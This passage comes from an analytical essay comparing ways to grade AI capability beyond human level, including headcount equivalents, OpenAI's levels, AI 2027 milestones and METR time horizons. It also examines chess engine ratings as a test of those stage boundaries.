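| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts, in a tenth of the time | 200,000 people, if the group has 20,000 |
| Hyperhuman (Hall) | 1,000 tightly integrated epihuman AIs | About 1 million people |

Google DeepMind's ASI is closer in ratio to epihuman than to hyperhuman if only the size of the human group is counted, since 20,000 is 20 times a thousand and a million is 50 times 20,000. Including the time limit makes it much closer to hyperhuman. With a group of 90,000, the rate would equal that of 900,000 people, almost the same as Hall's figure.

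This conversion treats one person working for ten years as equivalent to ten people working for one, and it assumes that adding people always adds ability. Genewein and colleagues make a strong case that numbers matter. They imagine millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to ASI, even if no single AI were above human level. How much such a group could achieve depends on the kind of task.

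### What more people and more time can do

The work of proofreading a thousand unrelated books divides almost perfectly among people. If one person takes a thousand days, a thousand people take one day, and so does one person working a thousand times as fast.

Most large projects have some steps that have to wait for others. Suppose a tenth of the work can only be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly. With a thousand people, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000 of the original time, a speed-up of 9.9. With a million people, the speed-up is still just under 10. A single mind running a thousand times as fast would also speed up the sequential part if that part consisted of thinking. But if a tenth of the time went on waiting for cells to grow or chips to be manufactured, its speed-up would also be limited to about 10.

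On other tasks, a group's result depends on its best member. The expected best score rises only slowly as the group grows, and adding copies of a member doesn't raise it at all, so the copying in Hall's epihuman AI would not help.

A search problem can show how much work one good idea saves. Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices with only one correct combination, and one person can check every combination of 30 choices in a year. Each further choice doubles the work, so a thousand people can manage about 40 choices in a year, and a million people about 50. With 60 choices, the million people would need roughly a thousand years. But if one person discovers a rule that settles 40 of the 60, that person can check every combination of the remaining 20 in less than nine hours.

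Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic field, and that most advances have come from searching more efficiently. A larger group still helps if it makes it more likely that someone will find the rule. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, a group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. But 1,000 identical copies of an AI system, given the same information, might all miss it.

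*Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (Laughlin et al., 2006) reports an experiment in which students had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. This result is weak evidence about projects with thousands of researchers, but it shows that the benefit of adding people can run out quickly.

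Large and small teams also seem to produce different kinds of research. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Smaller teams more often introduced ideas that displaced earlier work, while larger teams more often developed existing ideas. The study couldn't randomly assign people to teams, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of problems that large and small teams attract.

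Entire fields show diminishing returns too. Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That estimate counts each doubling as the same amount of progress. But a doubling adds many more transistors to a modern chip than it did to a chip from 1971, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously.

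Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Larger investments account for a factor of 2.5. Without them, growth is about 4.5-fold a year, and an 18-fold increase at constant cost takes just under two years. This is still very fast, but the additional researchers would only increase the amount of thinking, and they would also need experiments, some of which can't run any faster.

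AI groups may also gain more from each additional member than human groups do. A manager who gave each of 10,000 employees one minute of attention would need 167 hours, almost a week without sleep. Large organizations therefore rely on layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. AI systems can exchange information much faster and copy everything that one of them has learned. Genewein and colleagues think this could reduce the need for deep hierarchies, but they consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can match the benefits of human specialization.

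An evaluator can test part of this directly. Chojecki's scale includes a coordination score, which compares one agent with several on the same tasks and the same total budget, and measures how much of the possible improvement the group achieves. If a single agent scores 0.6 and the best group scores 0.8, the group has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, or 50 percent, before a deduction for problems such as deadlock. Because the budget is fixed, a group can't score higher just by using more computing power. Headcount comparisons such as Hall's don't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of extra computing power.

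### Whether quality differs in kind

If some problems can't be solved by any number of human-level minds, however long they work, then the ability of a system that solves them can't be expressed as a number of people. *Satori Before Singularity* explores this with a thought experiment about human-level AIs that live in a virtual world, think extremely fast and never have to compete for energy or materials. It asks whether their progress would reach a limit, and whether an AI+ could go beyond it. The essay's answer is a qualified yes, on the grounds that human cognition has a specific limitation that an AI+ might not share.

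Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit on AI, which they call the abstraction barrier. According to this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. For example, they think a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it limited to the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

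If the barrier exists, current methods would produce AI that surpasses people in speed and memory but not in quality. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group of such systems might still amount to ASI. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which requires an ASI to outperform research fields at virtually everything. Those fields sometimes develop new concepts within ten years, so a group of AIs would meet the definition only if it could form concepts that its members couldn't form alone.

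Hall thought people could understand any specific thing a hyperhuman AI did, and compared their position to that of individuals today. Most people know that a cell phone's battery runs down and that its coverage has gaps, but not how its transistors work. They can follow the progress of phones at that level even though they could not have predicted it.

But understanding a result is easier than finding it. Many students can follow a proof they would never have discovered, so people might understand everything an AI produced and still be unable to produce it themselves. Hall's claim is therefore compatible with a large difference in quality. It does count against the mouse comparison if that comparison is about understanding, because no explanation would enable a mouse to follow a proof.

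A person may be able to understand each part of something but not the whole. Suppose an AI produces a proof with a billion steps, each simple enough for a person to check in ten seconds. At 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 1,400 years to check them all. A team of 1,400 could finish in a year, but none of them would have followed the whole argument.

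## Stages defined by the work a system can take over

Another way to grade an AI is by the work people can hand over to it. Some scales define a stage by a job, such as programming, and others by how long a task would take a person. Employers and governments can understand such a scale without a theory of intelligence. But a system can take over a job only if it has enough skill, reliability and speed at an acceptable cost, so the definition of a stage has to set a standard for each.

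### OpenAI's five levels

On July 9, 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed employees five levels of progress towards AGI. Bloomberg reproduced the document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats its definitions. The table's other details come from PYMNTS and Quartz.

| Level | Definition in the document | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | OpenAI placed itself here in July 2024 |
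| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts for a user for several days |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Develops innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the levels, and Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders could still change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. The level descriptions include no tests, success rates or costs. Level 5 also doesn't specify the organization's size, which could range from a bakery with five employees to a carmaker with 100,000.

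A system also doesn't have to reach the levels in order. AlphaFold helps researchers develop drugs by predicting the shapes of proteins, but it can't hold a conversation. Whether it meets Level 4 depends on whether the level is worded as aiding in invention, which many programs can do, or as developing innovations on their own, which far fewer can.

### The AI 2027 milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives much more exact definitions. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. Three of its four milestones concern AI research, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI that does this research to speed up the development of its successors, much as Hall expected of epihuman AI.

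| Milestone | What the system must do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, on 5 percent of its computing budget | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best AI researcher, with the same speed and number of agents | 25 |
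| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best, with the same speed and number of agents | 250 |
| ASI | Exceed the best professional by twice the gap between the median and the best, at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

A multiplier of 5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. It counts only improvements in software, so a company can't raise it by buying more chips.

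Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold. The multiplier is only 5 because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Fast coding helps a little with each of these, for example by catching bugs before they ruin an experiment. They multiplied the separate gains to get 5.8, and settled on 5.

To estimate how much the superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland began one calculation with a staff that works 30 times as fast on the same chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they estimated would cut progress per hour to 22 percent of what it was, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the additional agents and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then roughly halved it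 because copies share blind spots, which gave 26. Another of their methods gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. They acknowledge that the forecast as a whole relies heavily on intuition.

One objection is that steps AI can't shorten, such as running experiments, limit how fast research can go overall. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a better researcher would choose more informative experiments and need fewer of them. This is a good answer, but it makes the higher multipliers depend on how much better than people an AI can get at choosing experiments.

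### Twice the gap between the median and the best

To estimate that, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from differences between people. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For "research taste" alone, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, the median was 3.25 times.

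They treat the gap as a ratio. If the median researcher's taste is worth 1 and the best researcher's is worth 3.25, doubling the gap means multiplying by 3.25 twice more. The superintelligent AI researcher's taste is then worth about 10.6 times the best researcher's, which is why the multiplier rises roughly tenfold, from 25 to 250. If they had treated the gap as a difference, the best researcher would be 2.25 above the median and the AI another 4.5 above that, at 7.75, which is only about 2.4 times the best researcher's value. Chalmers left the same choice open when he compared superintelligence with people and mice.

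Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the extrapolation by pointing out that research ability shows no sign of leveling off near the top of the human range. It would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive were also the best possible one. That is a good reason to expect that research ability can exceed the human range, but it doesn't show by how much, and they call their estimate highly speculative.

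Like a headcount, the multiplier stops working as a measure if an AI discovers something that people would never have found without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading a multiplier of 1,000,000 as a kind of average over fields where the AI is 1,000 times as fast and fields where the ratio is infinite.

### The December 2025 definitions

The same group renamed one milestone, added another and redefined the rest in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

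| Milestone | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (formerly superhuman coder) | Replace all the project's coders, so that work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, on 5 percent of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, on 1 percent of the computing power |
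| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the median and the top, measured in standard deviations |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI (new) | Automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| ASI | Do 95 percent of those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

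AI Futures Project dropped the requirements for 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents. A system could be a superhuman AI researcher under the December definition but not under the April one, so forecasters who use the name have to specify the version. Replacing "every cognitive task" with 95 percent of remote jobs also gives the top two milestones a clear aggregation rule, which most definitions of ASI lack.

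Measuring the doubled gap in standard deviations makes it depend on the size of the staff. Suppose a company's top researcher is better than 999 out of 1,000 of the kind of people it hires, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The superintelligent AI researcher must then be 9.3 standard deviations above the median. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 10²⁰ would be that good, so AI Futures Project imagines recruiting from parallel Earths. If the top researcher is only better than 99 out of 100, the requirement falls to 7.0 standard deviations. For ASI, the group reduces this problem by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American college admission test, had trained for the profession.

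### Task length as a unit

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed defining stages of AGI by time in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A "*t*-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* for the task. For example, a one-second AGI has to recognize objects at a glance, while a one-month AGI has to write large pieces of software. The definition turns AGI into a series of steps, but it is still hard to decide what counts as "most tasks".

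METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, made task length measurable for a narrower range of work, mainly software. Its researchers collect tasks whose results a program can check, have skilled people do them, and record how long the people take. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original 2025 study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide enough range. The easiest were 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems that experts work on for eight hours.

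An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which *P* is 0.8. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, since it may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

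Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, including these three, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

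At 50 percent reliability, Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, but at 80 percent it is only four minutes ahead. Many jobs need far more reliability than either level. Extending the same curves to 99 percent gives about 19 seconds for Opus 4.6 and 46 seconds for the older Opus 4.5. The curves aren't trustworthy that far from the middle, but an employer who can accept only one failure in a hundred can't use the 12-hour figure, which assumes 50 percent success.

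### The ceiling of the test

METR can measure a model accurately only if the test includes tasks the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper limit on its estimate (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, at the upper edge of the range, and METR cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, notes that METR has limited capacity and may skip some models, so a model without a published horizon may simply be untested.

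On November 20, 2026, METR extended the test with new tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

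### What the horizon depends on

A model's estimated time horizon can change when the test tasks change. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent (METR 2026). The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the older tasks. In the October data, it is 49 minutes.

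A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, notes that METR seems to have used more skilled people for the longer tasks. If so, an "eight-hour task" might take an ordinary professional much longer than eight hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample was very small and drawn from METR's peers. He also quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, and they seldom limit resources or penalize mistakes. These objections matter more when a horizon is read as the length of job an employer can hand over than when two models are compared on the same tasks.

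Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a trend line measured in doublings.

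METR has also tried using money as a unit. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human experts achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent an estimated 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure includes failed attempts and computing costs, which a time horizon leaves out, but the human figure came mainly from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

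### Whether outsiders can observe a boundary

Rules tied to stages need boundaries that somebody can check. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence and to require safeguards before each step up. So far, the companies have measured most of the relevant steps themselves.

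In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this on its own measurements of its internal work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. That doesn't contradict the claim, because interns get help too. But the definition doesn't limit how much help is allowed, so an outsider can't tell whether the system is working as an intern or as a tool that a researcher uses all day.

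Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as disclosed in the post. An outsider would need the underlying work records and an agreed meaning of "leads" to repeat the measurement.

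Anthropic has also set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, it reported that it had not reached that point. It gave METR 11 weeks of access to check, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR reported on November 5 that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate was a speed-up of about 2 times, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3.

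Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. Counting only 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7, a little short of a doubling. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 for the ends of the confidence interval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The comparison period also matters, because researchers were already using AI before October 2025. For the same reason, METR's 1.9 isn't a multiplier in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sense, which compares progress with that of a company that uses no AI for its research.

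METR's access makes this a better check than a company's own claims, but few others can repeat it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders can still plot the scores of released models, and thezvi concedes that one could argue from those scores alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

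Employees' estimates are not a reliable substitute for such measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The unit of measurement can even determine whether AI progress appears to be ahead of a forecast. Judging by the speed of research at Anthropic, thezvi concluded that AI was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam concluded the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on real internal work. In that data, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. Both can be right about their own measure, since benchmark scores can rise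 quickly while messy projects still need people.

### How the choice of stage moves a forecast

Metaculus has separate forecasts for two kinds of AGI. As of July 26, 2026, they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass four tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one must also pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, and assemble a model car.

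*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a more demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent. Combining the expert medians gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so an expert date comparable with Metaculus's would be later than 2050.

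Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the definition may not account for the whole gap. Comparing a single forecaster's answers avoids this problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that when work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AGI and perhaps 2030 for superintelligence.

People who agree on the stage can still disagree about which measurement marks it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Lifland's median was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. At 2,000 working hours a year, those are 20,000 and 250 hours, or 6.3 doublings apart. With their estimated doubling time of 4.5 months, that gap moves the forecast by more than two years.

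An AI that outperformed people at coding tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a model in which each doubling takes less time than the last. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions unchanged, switching to steady doubling delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

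## Chess engines against the stage boundaries

Chess players have measured their ability for decades, and engines have crossed the whole human range, from beginner to world champion. Chess is therefore a good test of where the stage boundaries fall and whether anyone can distinguish between levels above the best human player.

### What an Elo rating predicts

The expected score that Elo ratings predict counts 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For a single game, it is

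*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws, so an expected score of 0.75 can mean three wins in four games or two wins and two draws.

It also works in reverse, because a known score implies a rating difference:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*))

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, with two wins, one loss and three draws. That score implies an Elo rating 400 × log₁₀(3.5/2.5), or about 58 points, above Kasparov's. Because the match had only six games, a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 160 points below Kasparov to 350 above him. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would have put Deep Blue 58 points below him. A year earlier, he had beaten a previous version of the machine by 4 to 2.

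A player rated 750 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^1.875), or about 1.3 percent. That is equivalent to drawing one game in every 38 and losing the rest. In games between people of very different strength, however, the weaker player tends to do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957 and the end to 2006. It uses a rating of 800 as beginner level and gives a 1957 program about that rating. Alex Bernstein wrote the first complete chess program in about the same year, so programs seem to have entered the human range as soon as they could play at all. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had reached by then.

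The starting date is the weaker of the two because it comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source for it. Internet Chess Club (2025) gives 1967 as the year by which programs such as MacHack could beat people, or at least beginners. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the Swedish list from its start in 1984 and reports that Shredder 9 passed the human level in 2005.

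| Year | Program | Rating or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Probably Bernstein's | About 800 |
| 1967 | MacHack | Beats beginners |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beats the world champion in a match |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2020 | Leader of the Swedish list | 3558 |

The diahuman phase of chess lasted 49 years by AI Impacts' dates, or 30 if it began with MacHack and ended with Deep Blue. Deep Blue's win is a poor end date, because grandmasters drew three matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003. People stopped arranging such matches only after Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. The best programs and the best players were about equal for several years, and no single event marks when the programs moved ahead.

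Progress didn't slow down at the top of the human range, and the strength of the best human player doesn't seem to have made further gains harder. The figures in the table imply an average gain of 31 points a year up to 1984, 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Faster computers account for part of the gain in each period.

The end date also depends on how the Swedish testers set their scale. In a reply to De Billoëz (2026) in the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, John Kominek lists each time the testers lowered every program's rating to bring it into line with human ratings. These reductions totaled about 280 points between 1985 and 2000. The last one was 100 points, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate of the time.

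### Ratings beyond the human record

Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014 is the highest rating any person has reached. Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between chess engines, listed Stockfish 19 at 3905 on November 27, 2026, and a development version at 3920. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported higher ratings for games that start with the pieces on shuffled squares, with the engine Reckless first at 4101.

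We can't measure how far engines are ahead of people by subtracting 2882 from any of these ratings. Stockfish 18 appears on three of the lists, with a different rating on each.

| List | Stockfish 18 | Predicted score for a person rated 2882 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess324, with some pieces shuffled (Banks) | 3829 | 0.43 percent |
| Long games from lopsided openings (Pohl) | 3875 | 0.33 percent |
| Fischer random chess, with the back row shuffled (Banks) | 4093 | 0.09 percent |

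Carlsen would draw about one game in 117 by the first figure and about one in 530 by the last. The ratings differ because an Elo rating has meaning only within a pool of players connected by games, either against one another or through common opponents. The results determine the differences between ratings but not their overall level, so somebody has to choose a reference point. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other ratings from there. He could have set it at 1000 without changing any prediction about a game between engines. He calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human ratings exist for engines at this level.

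Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't be enough to convert one scale into another, because the points may differ in size. The Computer Chess Index (2026) ran some of its engines as players on Lichess, a website where people play chess. The best straight-line fit divided an engine's rating by 1.8225 and added 987, so a gap of 100 points between two engines shrank to about 55 on Lichess. The project warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

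It isn't clear whether engine ratings are too high or too low by human standards. Stefan Pohl, in the same thread as Kominek, says computer ratings always inflate. Kominek replies that calculating all the ratings at once prevents the kind of inflation seen in human lists, and prefers to say that the scales stretch and shrink. In an earlier thread, *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019), one contributor considered a major engine list conservative compared with human ratings. Another pointed out that an engine's strength depends on its hardware. He would bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic if it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but on Minic if it ran on the hardware used in an engine championship.

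The human record also changes over time. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes an analysis of 125 years of professional games, which found that people choose the engine's preferred move more and more often. The rise is steepest among players born after about 1980, who were still learning when strong engines became available at home. Engines therefore account for part of the human record of 2882 against which they are measured.

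### Deep Blue at Level 4, Stockfish at Level 5

Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at Level 4, which requires the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Stockfish and AlphaZero at Level 5, which requires outperforming everyone. They describe these placements as approximate and don't explain them.

Deep Blue easily meets the standard for Level 4. Kasparov was rated 2795 at the time of the match, so even the bottom of the confidence interval puts Deep Blue at about 2630. Fewer than 231 people had a rating that high in 2015. Millions of adults can play chess, and one percent of just one million is 10,000.

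Deep Blue also met the standard for Level 5 if "outperforms" means beating the best person in a match. If it means being the stronger player, six games can't establish that, as AI Impacts also points out. Level 4 is then the highest level the evidence supports, which is a defensible reason for the placement. But the table also puts AlphaGo at Level 4, although a version of it beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. It looks as if Morris and colleagues kept Level 5 for later, stronger programs. Their definition doesn't support that, because it compares systems only with people, so a machine that outperformed everybody in 1997 would not drop a level when somebody built a better one.

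Stockfish belongs at Level 5 by any reading, although no leading player has faced it on equal terms in a serious contest for years. The evidence is that programs of 2005 and 2006 beat the best grandmasters, and every leading engine since then has beaten the ones before it. These results show that Stockfish is stronger than any human much more reliably than they show how much stronger it is. The level also depends on the computer and the amount of time the program is given. Stockfish outperforms everyone when it runs on a good laptop, but not when it is restricted to a few positions per move.

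### Many players against one

Level 5 covers both an engine slightly better than Carlsen and one that could beat a thousand grandmasters working together. Hall's epihuman level separates the two engines by the number of people, and chess players have tried something similar.

In 1999, Kasparov played a single game on the Internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team voted on each move, with suggestions from four young experts, and each side had 24 hours per move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said afterwards that he had put more effort into the game than into any other in his life. The crowd played far better than its typical member, mostly because it had good analysts and a forum for comparing ideas. Kasparov had the advantage of being able to read that forum. In 2025, more than 143,000 people held Carlsen to a draw in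 a similar game from a shuffled starting position.

Neither game measures Hall's headcount, because he had in mind a thousand *very bright* people, and few of these voters were near grandmaster strength. Voting is also a poor way to play chess, because the majority can start one plan one day and a different one the next. The games do show that 50,000 players together are not 50,000 times as strong as one player, or stronger by any other simple multiple. A proper test would pit a thousand grandmasters, organized however they liked, against Stockfish. They might well draw, because they would only have to avoid losing and could check every move for blunders. Even a draw would not show that Stockfish was equal to a thousand grandmasters rather than two thousand.

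### A thousand times as long to think

Hall also describes epihuman AI as one bright person with a thousand times as long to think, or about ten doublings. After ten doublings, a player who normally has two hours for a game would have 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work on one game.

Kominek measured how much an engine gains from examining twice as many positions per move. In 648 games, Stockfish 11 examined about 537 million positions per move and scored 56.4 percent against a copy that examined half as many, a difference of 45 Elo points. Ten doublings with the same gain would add 450 points. But in his larger list, which combines these games with results against many other opponents, the two settings are only 15 points apart, and ten doublings at that rate would add 150. Neither figure can be right for all ten doublings, because extra time helps less as play improves. Kominek found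 that the ratings of Stockfish versions 12 to 15.1 leveled off at around 3600.

No comparable measurement exists for people. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) keeps separate ratings for slow, rapid and blitz games, but these can't show how much extra time improves play, because both opponents get the same amount. If everybody played 300 points better in slow games, the slow ratings would look the same as they do now. To measure the effect, researchers would need many games in which one player has far more time than the other.

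In 1994, Kasparov lost a rapid game to the program Genius and a blitz game to Fritz, yet two years later he beat the much more powerful Deep Blue in slow games. People apparently gained more from extra time than the engines of the day did, so the date when engines overtook people also depends on the time limit. If the engine's time stayed the same, a person would have to gain 75 points from each doubling of thinking time to make up 750 points in ten doublings. That is more than Stockfish 11 gained from its doubling, but people start from a worse standard of play and have more mistakes to remove. It's an open question whether Carlsen with a year per game could match Stockfish with two hours.

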